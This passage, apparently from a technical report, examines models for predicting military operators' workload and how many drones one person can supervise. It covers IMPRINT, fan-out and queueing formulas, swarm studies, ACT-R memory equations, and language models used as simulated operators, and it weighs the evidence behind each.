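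The researchers compared IMPRINT's predictions of how long it takes to speak a message with 3,874 real messages. The correlation was 0.65, so the predictions accounted for about 42 percent of the variation in speaking time. The predictions are useful for estimating radio traffic, but this check doesn't validate IMPRINT's workload scores.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed a better trial. In one segment, the driver drives between two checkpoints, the crew chief looks for threats and the commander follows the battle. In the next, the crew chief also monitors a robot. Because only one duty has changed, testers can attribute any difference in the crew chief's workload or performance to monitoring the robot. A requirement could be based directly on this kind of comparison, for example that a gunner controlling the robot shall find at least 90 percent (an invented figure) as many targets as when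 not controlling it. Joyner's participants found only 69 percent as many while steering, so their arrangement would have failed this requirement.

### Estimates for a job that nobody has done

IMPRINT's workload scores come from people's judgement, and small differences can change the result. In the grid reference example, an analyst who gave listening a cognitive score of 4 instead of 5 would get a sum of 7, and the warning would disappear. Two competent analysts could easily differ by one point. Analysts can rerun the model with a range of scores and report which overloads appear in nearly all the runs, but this won't correct a mistake present in every run, such as leaving out a task.

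Adding demands together is also crude, because two tasks that can alternate every few seconds are scored much like two that each need unbroken attention. The penalties for conflict help, but someone has to choose their values too.

Task analysis is hardest when the job does not exist yet. If a system is already in service, analysts can watch its crews. Hunn and Heuckeroth (2006), for example, collected field data from crews of the Army's Shadow drone for their IMPRINT model. Mitchell had no crews to watch when she modelled the gunner's job in Future Combat Systems, and no soldier ever did that job because the Pentagon cancelled the program in 2009. Without crews to watch, analysts have to borrow from similar jobs or ask experts to imagine the new one, though they can at least find out what recruits already know how to do. Analysts face the same problem with newer plans. Cheng (2025), in the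 Army presentation *Warfighter Systems Integration of Robotic Combat Vehicle Controllers*, describes formations that will bring robots into units alongside people.

Defenders of the method reply that early estimates are meant to be rough. The *User Guide Version 4.6* for IMPRINT presents it as a way to estimate staffing and training needs "very early in the acquisition process". At that stage a designer can change the layout of a crew station cheaply, and even a rough model can show which combinations of tasks need a trial. Mitchell's model did this well by identifying remote steering as the danger, and Joyner's participants found the fewest targets in that condition.

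The reply assumes that somebody runs the trials and can still act on the results. If a late trial shows that the gunner can't manage the robot, the Army can give the job to soldiers in another vehicle, but adding a fourth seat to a tank designed for three would be much harder.

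## Predicting how many uncrewed vehicles one person can supervise

IMPRINT can show whether a gunner has time for one robot, but many military programs aim to have one person supervise several vehicles. For example, the Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator software lets a single operator direct a mixed fleet, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Fan-out is the number of vehicles one operator can handle. If engineers can predict it, they can set a limit before anyone builds the fleet.

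### From two times to a number

The simplest prediction needs only two measurements. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator takes to bring it back up to that level. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the formula, which earlier researchers had proposed for ground robots:

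fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each of the sergeant's drones can search alone for 120 seconds before it needs a new area, and she takes 20 seconds to assign one. While one drone searches, she has time to assign areas to six others, so her fan-out is 120/20 + 1 = 7.

With seven drones, she would be working every second, and each drone would have to need attention exactly when she finished with the last. Her utilisation, the share of time an operator is busy with tasks, would be 100 percent. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance got significantly worse above 70 percent. With a 70 percent limit, she could supervise only four drones, because five would keep her busy 71 percent of the time.

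The result also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. If the commander accepts a drone circling over ground it has already searched, neglect time gets longer and the fan-out rises, although neither the sergeant nor the drone has improved.

### Why vehicles wait

Cummings and Mitchell argued that the formula was too optimistic because vehicles often have to wait for their operator. A drone waits during an interaction while she works out what to do. It waits in a queue if she is busy with another drone. It also waits if she has lost situation awareness and doesn't realise that it needs her. They counted the wait during an interaction as part of interaction time and added the other two to the formula:

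fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the sergeant's drones wait an average of 20 seconds, her fan-out drops from seven to 120/40 + 1 = 4.

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones that were attacking air defences. Most were officers or trainee officers, and none had operated drones in service. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person flew two half-hour missions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Three people worked from a table of times and targets, and three from a graphical timeline. Another three had a timeline on which the computer also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes. For the last three, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

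Waits from lost situation awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for waits during interactions and 35 seconds for queues. Participants forgot to fire at a target and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a threat area. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier mission into the formula, predicted capacity fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the computer's role. The 36 percent drop was for operators who only had to handle exceptions. Automatic firing spared them a lot of work, but they still failed to notice when a plan needed changing.

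The computer's suggestions backfired because participants who received them became absorbed in smoothing out future busy periods and lost track of what their drones were doing at the time.

These percentages compare two formulas. Every participant supervised four drones, so the experiment could not test how many would have been too many. Cummings and Mitchell also warn that 12 people are too few to generalise from. They inferred lost awareness from inactivity, so a participant who had noticed a problem and was still thinking about it would have counted as unaware.

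### The formulas against real teams

A better test is to vary the number of vehicles and see where performance peaks. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall and Cummings (2008) had 12 people direct two, four, six or eight simulated robots. The operators had eight minutes to collect as many objects as possible from a maze and get every robot out. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for identifying a target in a video image. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

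Teams did best with four to six robots. The table gives the average times per robot. The last three columns are calculated from them.

| Robots | Interaction (s) | Neglect (s) | Waiting (s) | Fan-out, no waiting | Fan-out with waiting | Operator busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 74% |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 84% |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 90% |
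| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 93% |

The original formula gives between 2.2 and 4.3 robots, depending on which team's times are used. Crandall and Cummings put the lowest figure at 2.45, but their published averages give 2.2. The formula with waiting is more consistent but less accurate, since it predicts that nobody could handle even two robots.

One reason for the inconsistency is that neglect time depends partly on how many robots the operator supervises. With only two robots, operators often stepped in before a robot needed help, which shortened the measured neglect time. An engineer who measures neglect time with only a few robots will tend to underestimate how many an operator could handle.

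The formula with waiting is probably wrong because it counts all waiting as time the operator has lost. That is reasonable when she is idle, unaware of a problem. But when a robot waits in a queue, she is busy with another robot, and the formula already includes that work. Waiting also did little harm in this mission. Robots in teams of eight spent half their time waiting, yet those teams collected as many objects as teams of six. Waiting would matter more for a drone within range of an air-defence missile.

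The 70 percent rule is no more accurate here, as it would have limited these operators to one robot. The operators probably filled spare moments with optional adjustments to the robots' routes, which made them look busier than they needed to be.

### Forecasting a design that nobody has used

Designers usually want to know more than the maximum number of vehicles one person can supervise. They may be choosing, for example, between a better display and a more independent vehicle. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in a paper also titled *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, built a simulation to answer such questions.

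Crandall and colleagues began with second-by-second logs of people doing the maze task. The logs recorded which vehicle the operator was serving and which of 22 states each vehicle was in, such as carrying an object along a known route. From these they extracted what happens to a vehicle during an interaction, what happens to it when the operator leaves it alone, how long the operator takes to choose the next vehicle, and which one she chooses. The simulation picks samples of each from similar moments in the logs and strings them together into a new mission. They ran it 5,000 times and averaged the results.

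To forecast the effect of a new design, the researchers edited the samples. One design added image software that suggested two possible cities and was right 70 to 75 percent of the time. In a separate trial, the software saved about five seconds per search, so they shortened the searches in the logs accordingly. In another design, a vehicle that had been idle for 15 seconds chose its own destination unless the operator overruled it. To model this, they replaced long idle periods with journeys from elsewhere in the logs.

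Crandall and colleagues then compared the forecasts with the results of 64 people, 16 for each combination of aids. Each person directed teams of two, four, six and eight vehicles. For the image software, every forecast fell within the 95 percent confidence interval of the observed average. For the more independent vehicles, the forecasts of objects collected also fell within the interval, but small teams lost more vehicles than the model predicted. The researchers suggest, without direct evidence, that operators trusted the vehicles too much. With both aids together, the model predicted more objects collected and fewer vehicles lost than observed at every team size, although only one forecast fell outside its confidence interval.

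This result is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding. With 16 people in each group, the intervals are wide. Neither aid on its own produced a statistically significant increase in objects collected, so a forecast of no change might also have passed in some cases. All of the model's misses overestimated the system's performance, which is the dangerous kind of error for anyone setting a limit.

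A later forecast failed more clearly. Crandall and Cummings used the model to work out the order in which an operator should serve eight vehicles, then had software choose the next vehicle for 12 participants. The participants collected significantly fewer objects than the model predicted. Because they hadn't chosen the vehicle themselves, they needed longer to work out its situation, and each interaction took about 1.6 seconds more than the model assumed. The forecasts were accurate with the correct times, but Crandall and Cummings only knew those after running the experiment. They had already needed to update the model once, because a computer upgrade had made the mouse wheel more sensitive and people found cities faster.

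An engineer can therefore use such a model with some confidence when a change affects one step and a small trial can measure that step. If the change may also alter what operators notice or trust, the engineer needs a trial of the whole job.

### Queues, workload and trust

*Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations* (Wang and Kosowski, 2019), a review for Australia's defence department, compares two ways of simulating an operator. A discrete-event model treats the operator as a server with a queue. Tasks arrive at random from the vehicles, the environment or the operator's own wish to change a plan, and the operator handles them one at a time by priority. A system-dynamics model tracks quantities that change continuously, such as trust or the number of pending tasks, and how they affect each other.

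Even a very simple queue improves on the fan-out formula. Suppose the sergeant's drones still search for an average of 120 seconds and need an average of 20, but both times now vary at random (they follow an exponential distribution). She notices every request at once and takes them in order. Standard queueing equations then give these results:

| Drones | Operator busy | Average wait | Requests waiting over 60 s |
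|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 11 s | 4% |
| 5 | 64% | 16 s | 7% |
| 6 | 74% | 23 s | 12% |
| 7 | 81% | 32 s | 19% |

With seven drones, the operator is idle almost a fifth of the time, yet almost a fifth of requests wait more than a minute. This happens because requests sometimes come in bunches, and she can't deal with them in advance during quiet periods.

A person's speed also changes with workload, unlike the server's in this table. The models in the Australian review use an inverted U, in which performance is best at moderate workload and falls when the operator is bored or overloaded. Discrete-event models represent this by making the operator slower to notice a request when her utilisation is too low or too high. Wang and Kosowski report that including workload in one such model corrected its tendency to overestimate performance.

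The inverted U can turn a temporary backlog into a lasting one. Below the peak, more pending tasks make the operator work faster, and the backlog shrinks. Past the peak, more tasks slow her down, so the backlog grows and slows her further. A designer needs to know where the peak lies, but the theory doesn't specify this. The Yerkes-Dodson law of 1908, which came from experiments on mice, inspired the curve. Modellers fit the curve's shape to simulator trials, and Wang and Kosowski warn that the resulting values apply only to those cases.

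System-dynamics models can also include trust explicitly. In the version they describe, trust is a percentage that moves towards the capability the operator perceives in the automation:

change in trust = (perceived capability − trust) / trust change time

Suppose the sergeant's trust is 80 percent, she now perceives a capability of 50 percent, and her trust change time is ten minutes. Her trust at first falls by three percentage points a minute, then more slowly as the gap closes. It is still 77 percent after one minute and 61 percent after ten. An operator like this would keep relying on a faulty system for several minutes, whereas a Patriot crew had at most about one minute to decide.

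Trust then feeds back into performance. When the system does worse than the operator expects, her trust falls and she intervenes more. The models assume that her interventions help, so performance and trust recover. But each intervention adds to her workload, and past the peak of the inverted U, more intervention can reduce performance. The operator also judges the automation by the performance of the whole system, which includes her own corrections, so she may come to trust a poor system because she has been compensating for it.

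Wang and Kosowski rebuilt two of the system-dynamics models and got similar outputs. This shows that the published equations work as described, but it doesn't validate them against data from people. They note that essentially all the models they reviewed came from one group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Cummings, Crandall and Nehme all worked there, so much of the evidence on fan-out has the same origin.

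### From a prediction to a cap

Some limits on vehicles per operator come from the law. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering and operations, notes that US civil rules let a person fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. A military requirement that limits how many mostly self-flying drones one person supervises needs a better justification than that rule.

That reason has to come from the mission. Suppose a drone that waits more than a minute will probably lose the truck it is following, and the commander can accept waits that long for 5 percent of requests. According to the queue table, an operator can meet that standard with up to four drones. The requirement might then be that one operator shall supervise no more than four drones, and that with four, at least 95 percent of requests shall receive attention within 60 seconds. As with any measure of speed, testers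 should also score the quality of the operator's decisions.

The calculation assumes that the sergeant notices every request. If she overlooked one in ten for more than a minute, about 14 percent of requests would wait too long with four drones, and 10 percent would with one drone, unless she became more attentive. Lowering the cap would therefore do little to prevent these lapses. A better alarm might prevent some of them, and designers should probably try one before reducing the number of drones, because lost awareness caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

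The sergeant's 20 seconds is also an average. An operator who needs 30 seconds has a fan-out of five instead of seven, even before counting any waiting. In Crandall and Cummings's first experiment, people who took longer to find cities tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.72). A cap based on the average operator would overload many slower operators, so the requirement should specify what share of trained operators must pass.

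Operators can't be relied on to limit how many vehicles they use at once. Crandall and Cummings's participants had eight robots and, on average, sent more than six into the maze in the first minute, although they couldn't manage that many. Near the end they sent in too many again and then lost some trying to get them out. If the limit matters, the software has to enforce it or at least warn the operator.

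A fixed limit on vehicles per person may waste capacity when operators can help each other. Wang and Kosowski describe a 2014 model of two operators who share one queue. Helping was useful when the work was unevenly distributed but unnecessary when it was even and predictable.

The simulator missions were too short to show what happens to an operator after five quiet hours, when boredom may matter more than the number of drones. Cummings and Mitchell ran theirs several times faster than real time, so that a strike lasting hours fitted into 30 minutes, and the maze missions lasted eight minutes. Testers should therefore test the cap in a long, quiet mission as well as a busy one, and try five and six drones to find out how quickly performance deteriorates above the cap.

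### Swarms

All these models assume that vehicles work independently and that the operator deals with them one at a time. If she can instead give one order to a group of 15 drones as quickly as to a single drone, a fan-out of seven groups means 105 drones.

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a test of this kind of control at Fort Campbell in November 2021, in an exercise for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. A commander in a virtual-reality headset directed a swarm of ground robots and drones, some of them simulated, through a mock town. The commander chose tactics, such as surveying a building, and software picked suitable vehicles and replaced drones whose batteries ran low. In a news article from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

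Adams and colleagues answer their title's question with "Yes!" The commanders completed their missions, and an algorithm that estimated their workload, mostly from sensor measurements, classified them as overloaded in only 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates. This shows that a limit of four or six vehicles does not apply when one person controls vehicles as groups. The study is weaker evidence that an ordinary soldier could do the same, because it had only two commanders, both trained members of the team that developed the system.

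An operator who controls vehicles as a group still has to deal with problems in individual vehicles. If each of 100 drones needed 20 seconds of personal attention once an hour, that alone would take up 56 percent of the operator's time. A requirement for a swarm should therefore limit both the number of vehicles and how often they need individual help.

Newer interfaces aim to make the size of the swarm irrelevant to the operator. *Fluidic Body* (2026) describes a controller with which a person shapes a swarm by hand as if it were a fluid. The manual effort should be the same for any number of robots, but the paper acknowledges that it hasn't shown this, and all its experiments used 16. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people steered a swarm of 25 through a helper robot, much as a shepherd uses a dog, and reported a lower workload. Because both studies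 kept the swarm's size fixed, neither can show how the operator's workload changes as a swarm grows. The experiments on gunners and robots also found that lower reported workload doesn't guarantee better supervision.

*FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality table for controlling drones, notes that operators of larger fleets have to keep switching between individual drones and the wider mission, which can weaken their situation awareness. Researchers still use fan-out to estimate how many vehicles one person can supervise, but Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, consider a universal swarm size impractical because the limit varies so much with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour.

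They also found that the effect of a given number of drones depends on how many there were before. In their experiments, 34 people recruited online watched seven-second clips of up to 24 coloured drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. After a small decrease in the number of drones, workload tended to stay higher than when the number hadn't changed. After a sudden increase of eight drones, participants were less accurate than when they saw the same number without a sudden increase.

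The effects of small changes were modest, and watching for a missing dot is much simpler than supervising a mission. But real swarms lose and gain vehicles, and an operator may have to take over a colleague's drones without warning. Tests of an eight-drone cap should therefore include operators who have just gone from four drones to eight, as well as operators who started with eight.

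## Simulating an operator's memory with the ACT-R architecture

Cummings and Mitchell's participants sometimes forgot requests they had seen, but queueing models of fan-out assume that operators remember them. ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational) can predict such forgetting. The psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues wrote this theory of human thinking as a computer program, which includes equations for how memories fade. *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (Stocco, Mitsopoulos et al., 2024) calls ACT-R the most widely used cognitive architecture in psychology, with about 1,000 publications.

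### Facts, rules and buffers

ACT-R provides fixed mechanisms for memory, vision, hearing and movement, but a modeller must add knowledge before it can do any job. The modeller writes facts as chunks, such as "drone 3 is low on fuel". Skills are written as production rules, which pair a condition with an action, such as "if a fuel warning is on the screen, then check which drone it refers to".

ACT-R has separate modules for sight, hand movements, the current goal and the retrieval of facts. Each module puts its results in a buffer that holds a single chunk, and production rules respond only to what is in the buffers. A simulated sergeant can therefore have thousands of facts in memory but use only one retrieved fact at a time. If she retrieves a grid reference, it replaces the radio frequency she retrieved a moment earlier. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues,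 2004) states that only one rule can run at a time and that each takes about 50 milliseconds.

These limits let a modeller work out when two tasks will interfere with each other, whereas IMPRINT mostly adds up their demands. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people named the pitch of a tone aloud and pressed a key to show where a mark had appeared. After practice, naming the pitch took 445 milliseconds alone and 456 when people did both tasks at once, while pressing the key took 279 and 283. An ACT-R model also showed almost no interference, because the tasks used different senses and different muscles and rarely needed a production rule at the same instant. Two tasks that both needed the eyes would have delayed each other.

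### The memory equations

Every chunk has an activation, a number that represents how available the fact is. Each time the operator sees or uses the fact, she adds a trace to it. Traces fade quickly at first and then more slowly, and the activation is the natural logarithm of their sum:

A = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d))

Here A is the activation, n is the number of times the operator has seen or used the fact, t₁ to tₙ are the seconds since each time, and d is the decay rate, which most modellers set to 0.5.

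The full theory adds a bonus for context, so a glance at the fuel gauge can help the sergeant remember a fuel warning. The bonus shrinks as she associates more facts with the same cue. The example below leaves out this bonus.

Activation determines the probability P that she can retrieve the fact when she needs it:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s))

The retrieval threshold τ is the activation at which the operator has an even chance of recalling an item, and e is the constant of about 2.718. The noise s represents random variation in activation from moment to moment. The more noise there is, the more gradually the probability of recall drops as activation falls past the threshold.

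If she does retrieve the fact, the time T in seconds depends on activation too:

T = F × e^(−A)

The latency factor, F, converts activation into seconds. Anderson and colleagues found that F is roughly 0.35 × e^τ across many models, so a fact with activation at the threshold, τ, takes about 0.35 seconds to retrieve.

*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains that forgotten chunks stay in ACT-R's memory, but their activation is too low for retrieval. A new cue or a random fluctuation can later raise a chunk's activation above the retrieval threshold, which matches the common experience of remembering something a minute too late.

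### An alert that appears once

Suppose an alert about drone 3 flashes on the sergeant's screen while she is taking down a radio message. She reads the alert but can't act on it until the message ends. This example uses a decay rate of 0.5, a retrieval threshold of −1.5 and noise of 0.25. These illustrative values don't come from measurements of drone operators.

If the message ends 10 seconds later, the activation is ln(10^(−0.5)) = −1.15. That is 0.35 above the threshold, so the probability of recall is 1/(1 + e^(−0.35/0.25)), or about 0.80. After 60 seconds, the activation is −2.05 and the probability is about 0.10. If she saw the alert both 60 and 10 seconds ago, the traces add up to 0.129 + 0.316 = 0.445, the activation is −0.81 and the probability is about 0.94.

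Retrieval time hardly matters here, and a designer should worry instead about whether the operator remembers an alert at all. With Anderson and colleagues' rule for F, she needs about 0.25 seconds to retrieve an alert she saw once 10 seconds ago and 0.18 seconds if she has seen it twice.

The probabilities depend heavily on the two numbers that the modeller chose:

| Threshold | Noise | Seen once, 10 s ago | Seen once, 60 s ago | Seen 60 s and 10 s ago |
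|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.25 | 80% | 10% | 94% |
| −1.0 | 0.25 | 35% | 1% | 68% |
| −2.0 | 0.25 | 97% | 45% | 99% |
| −1.5 | 0.40 | 71% | 20% | 85% |

The last row uses the noise level that Anderson and colleagues describe as typical. In every row, a minute's delay greatly reduces recall and a second look restores it. An engineer can rely on that pattern much more than on any single percentage.

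The pattern is enough to justify requiring that the display keep an alert visible until the operator has acted on it or dismissed it. If the screen has no room, the display shall repeat the alert at least every 10 seconds. With the original values, the sergeant's chance of recall would fall to 80 percent just before the first repeat and stay above 97 percent from then on.

A matching requirement for the operator might be that people from the target audience shall act correctly on at least 95 percent (an invented figure) of alerts when another task occupies them for up to 60 seconds. Testers could time radio messages to arrive with the alerts and compare a single flash, a repeated alert and a permanent one. They need people for this because the calculation assumes that the sergeant reads the alert every time, but she may learn to ignore one that keeps repeating.

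### The Army's robot manager

Cassenti and Schaefer, in *Robotics Operator Manager ACT-R Model and Validation*, used ACT-R to study a job the Army was considering, in which a platoon officer would manage several soldiers who each operated a robot. The officer would decide where to send the robots and what to conclude from their reports, while the soldiers would do the driving and flying.

Sixteen civilian employees tried the job on a computer. In each trial they read reports of three or four possible explosives along a convoy's route and chose ground or air robots to inspect them. Each robot sent back a text message, and participants could also ask for an image or a video. They then decided whether to divert the convoy. In half the trials, limited bandwidth delayed the images, distorted the videos and made some robot operators unavailable. Half the trials also had a five-minute limit.

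The final model had 33 production rules. It scored the evidence for each warning sign, such as disturbed earth or an exposed wire. A mention in the initial report added 10 points, a mention in the robot operator's text 15, a video 27 and an image 45. The model counted a sign as present if its score exceeded 30, so an image alone was enough, but the report and the text together were not.

Each sign also had a strength, which started at 22. It rose by 5 when feedback showed that the sign had marked an explosive and fell by 5 when it hadn't. The model diverted the convoy if the strengths of the signs at a site added up to more than 35. At first that took two signs, but after three confirmations of the same sign, that sign alone was enough.

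The model's results were similar to the participants'. Participants made the right decision in 61 to 72 percent of cases, depending on the condition, and the model in 60 to 66 percent. Correlations between model and human results ranged from 0.71 to 0.98 across eight measures, including the number of images requested and trust in the network. Cassenti and Schaefer concluded that the model's steps probably match people's mental processes "with some degree of precision".

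That conclusion is too strong, because the modellers had adjusted the model until it approximated these same data. Participants sent no robot 13 percent of the time, so the modellers set the model to do the same. The probabilities of looking again at an image (56.2 percent) or a video (30 percent) also came from the experiment. Participants trusted the network less when bandwidth was limited, and the modellers reproduced this by starting the trust score at 40 instead of 45, but they could have reproduced the opposite result by swapping the two numbers.

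The statistics are also hard to interpret. Cassenti and Schaefer don't explain which values they paired to calculate each correlation. They report that with full bandwidth and a time limit, participants had a hit rate of 41 percent and a false-alarm rate of 83 percent. Under the usual definitions, accuracy could then be at most 41 percent, but they report 72 percent.

The model failed to reproduce one difference, the participants' higher accuracy with full bandwidth under time pressure. Cassenti and Schaefer suggested that the human result might have been a fluke, which is possible with 16 participants. But no test can show that a model is wrong if its builders can dismiss the data that contradict it.

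They also recommended that the Army select managers with good working memory and a wide useful field of view, and named a standard test for each. Both suggestions are plausible, but the experiment did not measure either ability.

### Software that reassigns tasks

The Air Force Research Laboratory has a more ambitious use for operator models in an autonomous manager, which is software that monitors a team and moves tasks between its members. If the manager included a model of each person, it could estimate the effect of moving a task beforehand, for instance whether an analyst who is doing well could take on another radio channel.

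Stevens, Fisher and Frame (2023), in *A Cognitive Model for Guiding Automation*, built an ACT-R model to simulate an operator's memory. The model performs a simplified version of an intelligence analyst's job, with four linked parts: it is shown a coloured letter as the target, searches for it on a crowded screen, listens for its name on several noisy radio channels, and applies a memorised rule to decide whether to act. If it fails to retrieve the rule, it guesses.

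Eight people did an easy and a hard version of the task for 30 minutes each. The model correctly ranked the four parts by accuracy and by speed and, like the participants, was slower on the hard version. It also predicted about 22 percent more workload in the hard version, based on how busy its modules were. The participants' ratings did not confirm this. Stevens and colleagues describe a slight tendency to rate the hard version as more demanding, but the averages they print are 59.0 for the hard version and 60.1 for the easy one. The difference was not statistically significant.

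Stevens and colleagues call this validation, but they compared the model with the same averages they had fitted it to. They describe the results as preliminary. The workload prediction matters most for an autonomous manager but has the least support. No tasks were reassigned during the experiment, so it could not show whether the model's advice would help a team.

An earlier simulation suggests why that would need a test. In *Using cognitive agents to design dynamic task allocation systems*, Fisher, Frame and Stevens paired five kinds of simulated worker with five kinds of manager and ran each combination 500 times. The workers were simple equations, not ACT-R models. One manager assumed that performance rises and then falls as workload increases, another that it only falls, and a third that each worker's accuracy on a task never changes.

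A manager did best when its assumption matched the workers, though sometimes only by a small margin. When the assumption was wrong, the managers with more complex models did badly. The manager that assumed constant accuracy was rarely the best but did moderately well with most workers. With workers who tired and recovered, the managers did about as well as one that assigned tasks at random. A program office that doesn't know how its analysts respond to workload should probably start with the constant-accuracy model.

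### Fit and prediction

In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler object to the habit of supporting psychological theories by showing that they fit data. They argue that a reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how precise the data are and what other results were likely. The trust scores in the Army model illustrate this problem, because the modellers could have matched almost any pattern.

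ACT-R is open to this objection because it has dozens of parameters. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold and latency factor have varied substantially between models. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a tutorial by an outsider, complains that even important parts of the definition, such as the decay rate, differ between sources without explanation.

Defenders of ACT-R can reply that its core equations are more constrained than this suggests. Anderson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people practised recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" for ten days. They were slower to recognise a sentence if they had learned other facts about the same person or place, and they became faster with practice. ACT-R's predicted times correlated with the real ones at 0.986. The modellers estimated two numbers from the data, but those only shift and stretch the predictions,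 so they could not have raised the correlation.

This is good evidence for the memory equations but much weaker evidence for an operator model that uses them, because the modeller adds dozens of rules and often new parameter values.

Stocco and colleagues recommend comparing models by likelihood, the probability that a model would produce exactly the data observed. None of 15 recent journal papers on ACT-R used it. Suppose 16 of 20 operators remember an alert after 10 seconds. The probability of that result is 0.22 under a model that predicts 80 percent recall, but only 0.005 under one that predicts 50 percent. The data therefore favour the first model by about 47 to 1. Standard formulas also penalise a model for each adjustable parameter.

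Likelihood still measures fit, so a tester should also ask for a prediction made in advance. A modeller could test one group's recall of alerts seen 10 and 30 seconds earlier. If the group recalled 80 percent after 10 seconds and 31 percent after 30, and decay stayed at 0.5, the threshold would be −1.5 and the noise 0.25. The equations would then predict 10 percent recall after 60 seconds and 94 percent after a repeat, and the modeller could check both predictions against a second group.

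### Average operators and expensive models

Even an accurate average can mislead when operators differ widely. If half the operators in a unit have a threshold of −2 and half have −1, the first half remember 97 percent of alerts after 10 seconds and the others remember 35 percent. The unit's average is 66 percent, which is far from either group's rate.

Modellers can instead fit the parameters to each person to make a "cognitive twin", an approach in which Stocco and colleagues describe growing interest. Lebiere reported that the workload predictions of an earlier ACT-R model of air traffic controllers were sensitive to individual differences. Fitting a model to a person requires data from that person. For a crew not yet recruited, an engineer can run the model with a range of thresholds and set the requirement to suit the weaker simulated operators.

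Models also take a lot of effort to build. Freed, who developed a simulated operator for jobs such as air traffic control, warned that nobody will use such a simulation if preparing it for each new task takes too much work. The Army's robot manager model required 2,421 lines of code, an experiment and two versions.

An Air Force project on drone crews, which used a different architecture, also had trouble with the simulator. Deutsch (2006), in *UAV Operator Human Performance Models*, reports that his team could not get the planned drone simulator in time at a reasonable cost. They instead adapted an airliner cockpit they had already modelled, using the captain's seat as the drone pilot's station and the first officer's as the camera operator's. The working simulation ran an 18-minute mission in 21 seconds. Such a model can be worth building if engineers use it to compare many designs, but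 probably not if they need only one answer. Researchers have also used ACT-R to simulate a drone pilot that works with human teammates, which took far more effort than a model of one alert.

Language models may reduce the programming that ACT-R requires. In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026), Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT translate a model between ACT-R and Soar, another architecture. About 70 percent of its first attempts contained syntax errors, but all 12 translations worked after people corrected them over two or three rounds. The task was only counting, but the study used old versions of ChatGPT, and newer ones would probably need less help. *NL2CA* (2025) describes a system that turns people's written accounts of their experience into production rules. Neither method removes the need for human data, because a rule that runs correctly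 may not match how operators behave.

### Language models as simulated operators

It would take less work to skip ACT-R and have a language model simulate the operator, but memory is an obstacle. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine language models. People repeated 6.88 digits on average, whereas every model repeated 20 without error. Telling the models to act like participants in a psychology experiment made no difference on this task. Telling them that human memory is limited helped only a few, and the most advanced models were no better at imitating people than the others.

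Wang and colleagues then made the models answer from four short notes, since people can hold about four items in working memory. This brought the models' scores closer to human scores but didn't make their mistakes more human. People's wrong answers had the right length 55 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for models that had only been reminded of human limits. Those models typically changed one or two digits, while models with four notes tended to cut off the end of the list. A designer needs a model that makes the same kinds of mistakes as people, because an operator who knows that she has lost a grid reference will ask for it again, but one who has changed a digit may send a drone to the wrong place.

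Showing a model examples of real people's answers helped only when the examples came from the same task. If that is also true of military consoles, a program office would have to test operators on the new console before it could simulate them. Those tests would already provide much of the data it wanted from the simulation.

Language models do better at predicting how demanding people will find a task. In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to write emails, shop on a website or solve a mystery with a chatbot, and then rate their workload. A language model did the same tasks in the role of a person and rated the workload too. Its average ratings correlated with the human ones at up to 0.834. Like people, it also rated the harder versions of each task as harder than the basic one.

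It was less successful at comparing two sources of difficulty. On the website, people found a confusing layout more demanding than a more complicated purchase, but the language model rated the purchase as more demanding. The model also reversed the order for the emails, though the difference in the human ratings there was marginal. A console designer deciding whether to fix the layout or simplify the task could therefore get the wrong answer. Kuo and colleagues reduced the errors by rescaling the model's ratings, but they calculated the scale from the same human ratings they used to check it, so this is another fit, not a prediction. Ratings are also an imperfect guide to performance, as the Army's trial with tank crews showed.

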